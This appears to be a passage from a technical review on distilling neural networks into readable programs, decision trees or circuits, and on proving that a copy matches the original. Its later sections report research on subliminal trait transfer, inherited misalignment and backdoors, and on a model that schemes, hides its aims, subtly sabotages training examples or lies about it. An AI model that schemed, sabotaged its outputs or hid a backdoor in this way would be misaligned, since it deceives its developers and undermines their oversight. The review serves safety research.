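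Huang and colleagues think the failures reveal something about the models, since a model that relies on a mix of rules of thumb has no short program to find. This is a reasonable scientific conclusion, but it offers little help to a developer who needs a readable program to check.

### What 90% agreement means

Huang and colleagues call decompilation successful if the program matches the original model on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs. The two match on an input only if they agree at every position scored during training. For the algorithmic tasks, they must give the same most likely symbol at each of these positions. For formal languages, they must agree on which symbols are allowed.

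This test is stricter when the output is long. If the task is to copy 100 symbols and then write an end marker, the program has to match the model on all 101 predictions. If errors are independent, a program that matches on 99.9% of individual predictions would match on only about 90% of whole inputs. If the task is to find the most frequent character, the program has to match on just one prediction. Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. Their final programs averaged 95%.

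The claim that a program is equivalent to a network covers all inputs, so a single input on which they differ disproves it. A program that matches the network on 90% of sampled inputs has therefore been shown not to be equivalent. Even a 100% match would leave the inputs outside the sample unchecked.

The disagreements may also be concentrated on certain inputs. For most tasks, the sampled lengths were spread evenly up to 150, so a program that was wrong about every string longer than 135 symbols could still pass. Average agreement would also hide a rare input that triggers unusual behaviour. A proof about the program would not apply to the network on inputs where the two differ.

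### Small controllers into decision trees

Some small networks can be converted into a readable form without approximation. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert controllers, which read a few measurements and choose an action, into decision trees. The tree reaches the same choice through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares a weighted sum of the measurements with a threshold.

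The method works for networks whose hidden units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Such a unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to one weighted sum for each action, and the network selects the action with the largest sum.

Chang and colleagues give an example of a network with one hidden unit, which outputs max(0, x₁), and three actions, which score 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁). The tree first tests whether x₁ is above 0. If it isn't, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the network chooses action 1. If it is, the third score is x₁, and the tree tests whether x₁ is above 0.001. The network chooses action 3 if it is and action 1 if it isn't. A reader can easily see from the tree that the network never chooses action 2 and that its choice depends only on whether x₁ is above 0.001.

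For larger networks, the algorithm repeats three rules at each point in the tree:

1. If some hidden unit could be either on or off for the inputs that reach this point, split on that unit.
2. If not, but more than one action could still have the highest score, split on which of two actions scores higher.
3. If only one action is possible, stop and record it.

The algorithm can work out which branches are reachable by solving linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it leaves out any branch that no input could reach. Chang and colleagues prove that the finished tree chooses the same action as the network for every input made up of real numbers. The proof does not rely on sampling inputs or choosing an agreement threshold. However, computers round real numbers, so the network and the tree could still differ very close to a boundary.

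An exact conversion can produce a very large tree. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the upper bound on the tree's size is a power of the width of the hidden layers. The exponent grows with the number of inputs multiplied by the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, doubling their width multiplies the bound by 16 if there are two inputs and by 256 if there are four. The conversion was manageable for the two simulated tasks that Chang and colleagues studied, and they converted every controller in less than a minute. One task is to get a car out of a valley, using a controller that takes two numbers as input, and the other is to balance a pole on a cart, using a controller that takes four.

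The trees also made closed-loop verification faster, by up to 21 times for the car and two times for the pole. But when Chang and colleagues tried to check the car's whole journey at once, using a controller with only one hidden unit, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds for journeys longer than 38 steps with the network and 64 steps with the tree. For the pole, the solver didn't get beyond ten steps with any controller.

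They propose using the tree for verification while the network continues to run the system, which reverses the plan to replace the network with readable code. Because the tree and the network are equivalent, a proof about the tree also applies to the network, apart from rounding. Nobody has to understand the tree for this to work. A person can follow the three-leaf example at a glance, but deeper networks divide their inputs into more intricate regions when choosing actions. A large tree may be exact and fully inspectable without giving a reader any idea of what the controller is doing.

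## How is the distilled model shown to be equivalent to the original network?

Chang and colleagues convert networks into decision trees, and a theorem guarantees that each tree makes the same choices as its original network, so the two need no separate comparison. No such theorem covers programs produced by clustering or pruning, so these need an equivalence check against the original network.

### Grades of agreement

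Let f be the original network, g the distilled model and X the input domain. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos et al., 2022) defines the first three relations below. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2025), which is separate from the aircraft study, adds the fourth.

- *Identical outputs*: f(x) = g(x) for every x in X.
- *Outputs within a tolerance*: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, where ‖·‖ measures the size of the difference, for example as the largest gap in any single output.
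- *Same top choice*: for every x in X, the option that f scores highest is also the one that g scores highest.
- *Same top choice when the original is confident*: as above, but only for those x in X where f gives its top choice a probability of at least δ.
- *Agreement on a share of samples*: f and g agree on at least a stated fraction of inputs drawn at random from X.

Models with identical outputs also satisfy the other four relations, but a simplified model's outputs are rarely identical to the original's. A tolerance suits outputs that are quantities, such as steering angles. If a proof shows that g never steers by more than 20 degrees, and f always stays within one degree of g, then f never steers by more than 21. Tolerances add up, so three stages of simplification that each change the output by up to 0.1 may leave it 0.3 away from the original.

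Matching top choices suits models that sort inputs into classes. Two models can have nearly the same scores but different top choices, as with (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50), or very different scores but the same top choice, as with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Matching top choices would be a poor standard for a model that writes text by sampling from its output probabilities. The original might give a dangerous next word a probability of 0.1% and the copy 10%. Both could still have the same top choice, but the copy would produce the dangerous word 100 times as often.

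Agreement on samples, the kind of test used for D-RASP programs, is the only relation in the list under which the distilled model can differ arbitrarily from the original network on some inputs in X without a description of those inputs.

### Agreement on which inputs?

Two models can be equivalent on one domain and very different on another. Suppose the original network is f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and the copy is g(x) = ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If x is between 0 and 1, the second term of f is 0, so both models output x. Above 1, f stays at 1 while g keeps rising, so they differ by 1 at x = 2 and by 99 at x = 100.

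Pruning could easily produce this copy. If all the test data lay between 0 and 1, the unit that computes ReLU(x − 1) would never switch on, so removing it would simplify the network without changing any test result. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman et al., 2023) reported this pattern in simplified versions of trained networks, which matched the originals on inputs from a familiar distribution but diverged from them on inputs outside it.

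A domain is easy to choose when the inputs are a few physical measurements. Eleftheriadis and colleagues studied networks that steer a car to keep it in its lane, using six numbers such as its speed and distance from the centre of the lane. A lower and an upper limit on each number define the domain. Images are harder, because nearly all possible combinations of pixels look like static. Researchers therefore usually check small regions around real images, in which every pixel may change by a small amount. Teuber and colleagues criticise this practice because such regions don't necessarily correspond to anything meaningful, and together they cover very little of what a network might receive.

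### Same behaviour, different algorithm

Even identical outputs on every possible input do not establish that two models work the same way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components. One outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ ⊕ x₂, and one always outputs 0, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so the duplicates cancel and the network outputs x₂, just as the first component does alone.

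A circuit consisting only of the component that outputs x₂ agrees with the network on all four possible inputs. So does a circuit made of one component that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. A reader would conclude from the first circuit that the network doesn't use x₁, and from the second that it uses x₁ twice. Both circuits pass an equivalence check, so the check can't show which conclusion is right.

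The search procedure also affects which distilled model people read. If it tests components for removal one at a time, it removes the one that always outputs 0 and then stops, because removing any other single component would change the output. This leaves five components, although one would be enough.

Two algorithms that give the same outputs on the domain X can behave differently outside it or after more training. The choice of algorithm therefore matters if a developer uses the distilled model to predict the network's behavior in either case.

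### Asking a solver for a disagreement

A direct way to check equivalence is to search for a counterexample with a method that will find one if any exists, so that a failed search proves equivalence. The checker feeds the same input to both models, calculates the difference between their outputs, and determines whether any input in the domain makes this difference too large. Hadad and colleagues call their version of this arrangement a "siamese" encoding because it joins two networks at the input.

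Eleftheriadis and colleagues express the question as a formula for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of some variables satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Each unit in a network contributes one equation for its weighted sum and one either-or condition for its ReLU. In the example above, with a domain of 0 to 2 and a tolerance of 0.5, the conditions are:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 2
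- (x ≥ 0 and a = x) or (x < 0 and a = 0)
- (x − 1 ≥ 0 and b = x − 1) or (x − 1 < 0 and b = 0)
- (x ≥ 0 and c = x) or (x < 0 and c = 0)
- f = a − b and g = c
- |f − g| ≥ 0.5

The variables a and b are the two units of the original network, and c is the single unit of the copy. The last condition states the opposite of what the developer hopes to prove. A solver could satisfy all the conditions with x = 1.5, which gives f = 1 and g = 1.5, so this input is a counterexample to equivalence. If the domain is 0 to 1 instead, b must be 0, so f and g are equal and no input satisfies the last condition. The solver then reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that the models are equivalent on that domain.

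The same approach can compare a network with a program if the program performs a fixed number of steps, since each step can become a condition. A program that loops over a list has no fixed number of steps. The solver can check it on lists up to a chosen length, but longer lists need a separate argument, such as a proof by induction. Most solvers also can't handle exponentials, which rules out an exact encoding of several common operations, including softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

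### Two changed weights

Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested their encoding with Z3, a widely used SMT solver, on a laptop. They first compared networks with identical copies of themselves. Z3 confirmed that the copies were equivalent even for a network with 5.6 million parameters, which took about 24 minutes.

The next test used a network with 7,960 parameters that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with a single weight changed slightly. Z3 took 30 seconds to prove that the outputs stayed within very loose tolerances, but could not determine in ten minutes whether the top choice was always the same. With two weights changed, it could not resolve any of the questions in that time. The success with identical copies is therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform on a real distilled model, which differs from the original in far more than two weights.

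The solver found disagreements much faster than it proved agreement. It showed in less than two seconds that versions of the lane-keeping network from different points in training were not identical. But it could not determine within ten minutes whether their outputs ever differed by 0.5, which is about 29 degrees of steering and would be an enormous error.

A solver may be unnecessary when the domain is small and finite. Eleftheriadis and colleagues also trained networks to detect three consecutive 1s in a ten-bit string. The solver Z3 took three minutes to prove that one pair of networks always made the same choice, and it timed out on the two largest pairs. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so running both networks on all of them would settle any claim about how the networks behave on those strings almost immediately.

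### Why the worst case is hard

Proving equivalence is slow because the proof has to rule out a disagreement in every combination of ReLU states that can occur. Each ReLU may be on or off, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers are designed to rule out many combinations at once, but no known algorithm avoids exponential time in every case.

Deciding whether two ReLU networks' outputs stay within a tolerance of each other is coNP-complete. A disagreement is easy to confirm by running both networks on the input where they differ, but finding such an input is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether the networks' top choices match is also coNP-complete. Restricting the claim to inputs classified with high confidence does not remove this worst-case difficulty.

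Comparing two networks is at least as hard as verifying one. If g is a network that always outputs 0, then checking whether f and g are within ε of each other means checking whether the output of f always stays within ε of 0. A general method for checking equivalence would therefore also answer ordinary safety questions about a single network. These results concern the worst case, and particular pairs of networks may be much easier to compare. Still, the results suggest that a developer can't expect one tool to work on every distilled model.

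Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, accept the exponential computation to get a more informative answer. They translate each ReLU network exactly into a structure like a decision tree, with a formula at the end of each path, and can then subtract one structure from the other. Every path in the result combines a path from each network and ends with the difference between their outputs. In the example above, the result amounts to "if x ≤ 1, the difference is 0; otherwise it is x − 1".

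This is more useful than a single counterexample, because it identifies every input on which the models disagree and the size of each disagreement. A developer could decide whether those inputs matter, or restrict the distilled model to inputs where the difference is 0. Schlüter and colleagues demonstrate the technique on a continuous version of "exclusive or" with two inputs. The structures can grow exponentially with the size of the networks.

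### Bounding the difference

A method called bound propagation needs less computation. It starts from the range of possible inputs and works forward through the layers, calculating for each unit a range guaranteed to contain every value the unit could take. If the final range for g − f lies within the tolerance, the models are equivalent to within that tolerance. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the range may contain values that never occur.

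In the example, if x is between 0 and 2, then ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges puts f between −1 and 2. Since g is between 0 and 2, g − f must be between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but much too wide. For g − f to be −2, g would have to be 0 while f was 2, which doesn't happen for any x. The calculation doesn't use the fact that both models receive the same input.

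Teuber and colleagues keep some of this information by using zonotopes. These describe each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. With the same domain, x becomes 1 + e₁. Since x is never negative, ReLU(x) is also exactly 1 + e₁. But x − 1 is e₁, which may have either sign, so no expression of this kind can equal its ReLU. The method replaces ReLU(e₁) with

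½e₁ + ¼ + ¼e₂,

where the new unknown e₂ allows for the error. ReLU(x) cancels when we subtract f from g, which leaves this expression, and its range is −½ to 1. The upper limit is now exactly right.

If the result is still too wide, the checker can split the domain and try again on each part. From 0 to 1, the unit computing ReLU(x − 1) is off, so the difference is exactly 0. From 1 to 2 it is on, so the difference is exactly x − 1. Splitting works well here because there is only one input, but with hundreds of inputs the number of pieces can quickly become unmanageable.

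### Following the two networks together

Zonotopes also lose accuracy when both networks contain a ReLU that might be on or off. Suppose both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The two approximations have separate error terms, ¼e₂ and ¼e₃, which do not cancel, so the method gives a bound of ½ on the difference between two identical units. Errors like this build up over many layers.

Differential verification avoids the problem by keeping track of the difference between the networks at every layer. Paulsen and colleagues introduced it in a tool called ReluDiff. Suppose a layer of one network computes W₁u + b₁ and the corresponding layer of the other computes W₂v + b₂, where u and v are the values from the previous layer. Then the difference is

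W₁(u − v) + (W₁ − W₂)v + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the other two add the difference caused by the changed weights and constants. If the weights are nearly the same, those two terms add little. Applying ReLU to both sides can't increase the difference. The difference between two identical units therefore starts at 0 and stays there.

In the example, the two copies of ReLU(x) cancel before anyone has to approximate them, leaving a difference of ReLU(x − 1). When x is between 0 and 2, the exact range of this difference is 0 to 1, whereas bounding the models separately gives −2 to 3.

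Teuber and colleagues combined this idea with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff and compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks. They tested both tools on networks for collision avoidance and for handwritten digits, comparing each original network with a pruned version that had sometimes been trained further. For one set of digit networks, VeryDiff proved 352 claims that outputs stayed within a tolerance, while α,β-CROWN proved 175. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. It makes sense for a developer to run both kinds of tool, since each claim is either true or false and either tool might be the first to prove or refute it.

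Differential verification is much less promising for the readable programs that the extraction proposal needs. It matches each layer of one network with a layer of the other, and Teuber and colleagues note that it may offer less benefit as the networks' weights move further apart. A pruned circuit still has the original's layers, but the three-line D-RASP program for finding the most frequent character lacks the four layers of attention heads in the network it came from. The method therefore works best on the copies that have changed least, which are often the hardest to read.

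### Restricting the claim to confident answers

Tracking differences made VeryDiff slower at checking whether two networks always have the same top choice. Teuber and colleagues explain that this is a limitation of the approach, however the bounds are calculated. If the analysis shows only that the gap between the scores of the top choice and another option may be up to 0.4 smaller in g than in f, then a gap of 0.1 in f might become −0.3 in g, which reverses the choice. Because the gap in f may be arbitrarily small, showing that the networks differ only slightly is not enough to prove that they always make the same choice.

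If the original's gap is at least 0.6, however, the gap in g must be at least 0.2, so the choice stays the same. This is why Teuber and colleagues propose checking only inputs on which the original network is confident. They show that if f gives its top choice a probability of at least δ, where δ is at least ½, then its score exceeds every other score by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, this is ln 9, or about 2.2. A proof that the gap shrinks by at most 2 would guarantee that g makes the same choice as f whenever f is at least 90% confident.

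A claim of equivalence can cover a larger domain if it includes a confidence threshold. Teuber and colleagues say that pruning nearly always changes some top choices across a large domain, so a claim that they all match is usually false and can't be proved. They tested the weaker claim, with the threshold, on networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The regions they tested extended over standard deviations of the data rather than tiny changes to individual examples. VeryDiff proved 77 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

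Some of these guarantees were extremely weak. For three networks, the strongest result from either tool was a proof that the copy agrees with the original when the original is at least 99.99999% confident. Even a 90% threshold may exclude important inputs, because the original's confidence might be low precisely when a request is unusual. The guarantee places no limits on the copy's behaviour in those cases. Using a threshold also assumes that the original's confidence is a sensible basis for excluding inputs.

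### Certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues tested how much difference a formal check makes to circuit discovery. Starting with a whole network, they tried removing one component at a time by replacing its output with 0, and kept each removal if the remaining circuit was still faithful. In the ordinary version, they judged this by running the circuit and the network on three images. In the certified version, they used α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stayed within a tolerance of each other on every input in a region around the three images. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits from the ordinary version also stayed faithful throughout the region.

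Each network below is small. The components are single units in the digit network and filters in the other three. Filters detect patterns across an image. The region includes every image whose pixel values all differ from those of one original image by no more than the stated limit.

| Task | Components | Pixel limit | Tolerance | Ordinary circuits faithful throughout the region | Average time to find a certified circuit |
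|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Guiding an aircraft along a runway (TaxiNet) | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The certified circuits were all necessarily faithful throughout their regions, because the procedure kept only removals that the verifier had approved. They were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, averaging 19 filters rather than 16 for the photographs, for example. The ordinary version of the procedure took less than a second on average.

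The low figures for ordinary circuits reflect a very weak test, because three images can reveal little about a region with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A deliberate search for disagreements might have exposed many of the same failures with much less computation. The experiment doesn't compare certification with the best testing available, but it does show that a circuit can match a network on the images someone checked and fail to match it on images that look almost the same.

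The certificates for the three image classifiers also cover less than "faithful" might suggest, because they limit only how far the correct class's score can move. Another class's score could rise above it in the circuit but not in the network, and the two would give different answers. Hadad and colleagues also ran the digit experiment with a requirement that the correct class's score stay above the next highest, and 73% of the ordinary circuits passed.

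Removed components could take values other than 0, so Hadad and colleagues also tested a second kind of certificate that allows for this. For fixed input images, they let the removed components take any values they could have taken on images in the region, and required the circuit's output to stay close to the network's. Between 33% and 63% of ordinary circuits passed, depending on the task and on whether the procedure had replaced removed components with 0 or with their average value. This certificate is useful for claiming that the removed parts don't matter to the behaviour, but a developer who runs the circuit with those parts permanently set to 0 has less need of it.

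Certified circuits get larger, and so harder to read, as the region grows. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel in the digit images change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits grew from an average of 16 units to 29, out of the 34 in the whole network. They remained faithful throughout the larger region, while none of the ordinary circuits did.

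## If the copy is faithful to the original, why would it be aligned?

A faithful copy is aligned only if the original is. Suppose the original network f breaks its specification on some input x. If the copy g is exactly equivalent to f, then g(x) = f(x), so g breaks the specification on x too. A small tolerance changes little, because g still breaks any output limit that f exceeds by more than the tolerance.

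A copy that differs from the original may lack some of its faults, but it may also have new ones, and developers can't rely on the original's record to judge it. A developer may have run the original for a year without a serious incident, but if the copy behaves differently on inputs that nobody has identified, that year is weak evidence of how the copy would have done.

Equivalence is therefore evidence that the copy is faithful, not that it is aligned. It can allow a proof about one model to be applied to the other, as when Chang and colleagues verify a decision tree and apply the result to the network it came from. But the developer first has to show that one of the two models is aligned. If the only evidence for that is the original's test results, the claim depends on testing, which alignment by construction was supposed to avoid.

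There are three ways out, and each requires the developer to prove something different:

- *Check the copy directly.* The developer must prove that the copy meets the specification on every input in the domain where it will run. The copy doesn't have to agree with the original.
- *Edit the copy and verify it again.* The developer must prove that the whole edited copy meets the specification, because a change that removes one fault can introduce another.
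- *Leave the fault behind.* The developer trains a student model on selected outputs of the original, and must show that the student did not pick up the unwanted behaviour.

### Checking the copy instead of the network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes an early example of direct checking, a method called VIPER. It extracts a decision tree from a network that plays simple games or controls simulated machines, and the verifier then examines only the tree. At first the network plays and the tree learns to imitate its moves. Then the tree plays, and the network supplies the move it would have made in each state the tree reaches. VIPER adds these examples to the training data and repeats the cycle.

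VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong move loses a lot of reward, instead of simply maximising agreement with the network. Bastani and colleagues show why with an example in which the network earns 300 points by moving left along a row of states and turning off just before the end. A policy that always moves left disagrees with the network only at the turn but scores 0, far less than a policy that always moves right, which disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another exit worth more than 299 points.

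Bastani and colleagues' experiment with balancing a pole on a cart shows how a good copy can fail a specification. The network and the tree copied from it both earned a perfect score, which only required keeping the pole from falling. Neither was stable, meaning that neither was guaranteed to settle at the target position when it started nearby. To get a provably stable tree, they had to extract it from a different controller designed with stability guarantees. Even then, the proof used a polynomial approximation of the physics.

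VIPER's tree for the Atari game Pong has 769 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can follow trees that deep by hand. A machine can still check them quickly. Testing how far the game state could change without changing the tree's move took under 3 seconds per state. The same test on a neural network playing Pong took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states and timed out after an hour for a fifth.

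### Safer, or just easier to check?

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison on 26 planning problems, such as stacking blocks and driving a truck along a partly icy road. Each problem came with a teacher, a neural network that had learned to choose actions. The students were networks whose hidden units compute "and" or "or" over true-or-false inputs, so each unit is a logical formula. Some students learned to copy the action the teacher chose, and others learned to copy the score it gave to every action.

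A policy counts as safe if no run can reach a failure state before the goal, whatever the starting state and chance outcomes. The verifier had 24 hours for each policy. The students below take their inputs from conditions in the problem's description, which made their formulas shorter. For each problem, Putrich and colleagues selected the student with the best verification result.

| Policies | Average runs reaching the goal | Average runs reaching failure | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No answer in 24 hours |
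|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Students copying actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Students copying scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Verification was often at least ten times faster for a student than for its teacher. In the most extreme case, the time fell from over six hours to 43 seconds. Choosing the best of several students doesn't weaken these results, because a proof about one student holds no matter how many others failed.

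However, the faster checks mostly showed that the students were unsafe, unsurprisingly, since most of their teachers were too. By running the teachers, Putrich and colleagues found failures in 18 of the 21 that the verifier could not settle. Distillation usually did not remove the faults, but it made them easier to prove.

A student's safety did not reliably match its teacher's. The verifier proved a student safe on only four problems, and on one of these, a transport problem, the teacher was unsafe. Four teachers were provably safe, so at least one of them had no provably safe student. The developer therefore has to check each student directly. The specification also needs to require more than safety, because a truck that drives in circles forever never reaches a failure state.

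### Editing the copy

Bastani and colleagues also tried repairing a tree that played a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. They then used the solver Z3 to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen would always bounce back up within a fixed number of steps. If so, the same argument applies again after each return, and the player never loses.

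Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced this to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad move, and added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. Z3 then proved that the edited tree never loses. The researchers could also fix the problem by making the paddle slightly longer, which changes the environment instead of the policy. Each verification took about five seconds.

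The original network did not have this fault, so extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. The edited tree is less faithful in one respect than a perfect copy would be, but it has a guarantee that the network lacks. The repair was possible because the rules of the game gave them a complete specification to check against. Without one, they could have confirmed that the paddle now hit that particular ball, but they could not have ruled out that the new node caused other misses.

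### Leaving a fault behind

A developer who can't specify a fault precisely might hope to train it away by giving a student model only harmless examples of the original's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) reported that this can fail. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student on the remaining data. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect they call subliminal learning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, note that students in the same work also inherited misalignment from numbers, code and written reasoning.

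They also proved a theorem about it, which *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) restates. If the teacher and student share their starting weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J records how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a small positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and δ is proportional to

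δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative. The step therefore can't point away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the models start from unrelated weights, δ is large and the approximation no longer holds.

Giving the teacher and student independent starting weights is an easy precaution, but it doesn't reliably prevent traits from passing between them. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer in such pairs, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some, though it was usually much weaker than between models with shared weights. They trained small language models on number sequences and measured how much more likely the student became to name the teacher's favourite animal. Among students that exceeded every control, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model. It was 0.8 points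 when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their original training data, although one such student gained 61 points.

When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs from the same model. Their evidence mostly concerns harmless preferences in small models. Even so, a developer can't treat fresh starting weights as proof that a trait wasn't passed on.

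Inspecting the data is not enough either. *A balloon effect* (2026) reports that evening out a visible difference between two teachers' numbers, their average first digit, did not detectably reduce transfer. A wider ban on the values that carried the trait cut transfer to 26% of its original level.

### How much misalignment gets through?

Askin and colleagues measured the transfer of misalignment itself, using Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the ordinary model. The students started as copies of the ordinary model and learned from the teachers' answers to benign prompts, after another AI model had screened out misaligned answers. The students still gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, or 71.5% when they learned to match the teacher's full output probabilities.

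The choice of data made a large difference, and the two figures fell to 25.6% and 31.8% when the prompts were maths problems. Askin and colleagues also ran the process in reverse and found that an aligned teacher could bring a misaligned student close to the ordinary model's level. Both results make distillation more promising as a treatment, but neither shows that a particular student is free of a fault.

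Some faults are less likely to carry over to the copy. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) studied teacher models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here, the trigger made the teachers refuse almost every request. Students trained on the teachers' text refused triggered requests 1.7% of the time on average, slightly less often than models that had not learned from the teachers. But one student trained to match its teacher's output probabilities refused 85.5% of triggered requests, although its training data contained no examples of the backdoor.

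Most of these results come from a single training run each. They fit the simple explanation that a model's ordinary text contains little information about what it does when a trigger appears, while its full probabilities contain more. If so, more faithful distillation is also more likely to carry over a hidden fault.

Showing that a student did not inherit a fault also requires recognising the fault in a different form. The teachers used one fixed sentence to refuse. Mansurov and colleagues searched the students' replies for that sentence and found it in none of them. The student that refused 85.5% of triggered requests had learned to refuse in other words.

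### Should developers distil a model they suspect?

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses what to do with a powerful model that might be scheming, meaning that it pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers. It proposes taking a weaker model that is probably not scheming and training it to imitate the powerful model's outputs. This might be useful even if the scheming transfers, because it may be easier to find in the weaker model. If it doesn't transfer, the developer has a capable model that isn't scheming.

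The fault might not transfer, because the developer has more control over the data used to train the copy. To make the original capable, the developer may have had to train it on tasks where it learned to cheat, and the cheating may have led to scheming. Once the original is capable, it can easily produce examples of almost any kind of work, and the developer can select tasks on which it doesn't cheat. Distillation may also cost much less than the original training, so the developer can try several times.

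Redwood Research gives several reasons why this could fail. The suspect might sabotage its examples too subtly for the developer to notice. Even examples with nothing wrong in them might reveal enough about the suspect for training to recreate its internal structure, and experiments on subliminal learning make this a realistic concern. Training might also tend to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, in which case the choice of examples would hardly matter.

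The argument that a transferred fault would be easier to find depends on timing. At the start, the student is honest but too weak to understand subtle sabotage. By the end, it may understand the sabotage but lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands the sabotage and would still answer truthfully. To take advantage of this, the developer could question it throughout training and save the most suspicious examples for last. Redwood Research offers this as an idea to test and reports no experiment showing that such a period exists.

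A fault could also transfer and stay hidden, or transfer too weakly to notice. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues weakened two teachers' refusal of harmful requests by varying amounts, then trained students on the teachers' answers to benign requests (*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, 2026). They divided the increase in the student's rate of unsafe answers by the increase in the teacher's. For the most weakened version of Qwen2.5, the student's rate rose from 6% to 60% and the teacher's from 4% to 92%, a ratio of 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama-2, a teacher that gave unsafe answers to 45% of harmful requests produced a student that did so for only 5%, so a developer who judged that teacher by its student would have missed a serious fault.

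Redwood Research limits its proposal to students that learn from outputs. Copying the suspect model's internals, or starting the student from a pruned version of them, would lose many of the safety benefits. This is a problem for extraction methods such as D-RASP, which build a readable program by pruning the original network. VIPER avoids the problem for small controllers, because its trees learn only from the network's choices and evaluations of moves. In all these experiments on language models, the student is another neural network, so a developer who keeps a fault out of it still has a model that nobody can read.

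## What do proofs about each component establish about the whole model?

Proofs about a model's components extend to the whole model only if a further proof covers how the components fit together. Without one, small errors may grow as they pass through the model, or a component may receive inputs that its proof did not cover. The most detailed work on this problem is research on compact proofs, which keeps the original network and uses an explanation of its parts to prove claims about the network's behaviour.

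### From an explanation to a guarantee

The method comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network.

A compact proof consists of a program, called the verifier, that computes a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the verifier on a network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation needed to run the verifier.

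The simplest verifier runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. A verifier that always returns 0 is also valid and takes no work. With an explanation of the network, a verifier can return a valid result above 0 without checking every sequence.

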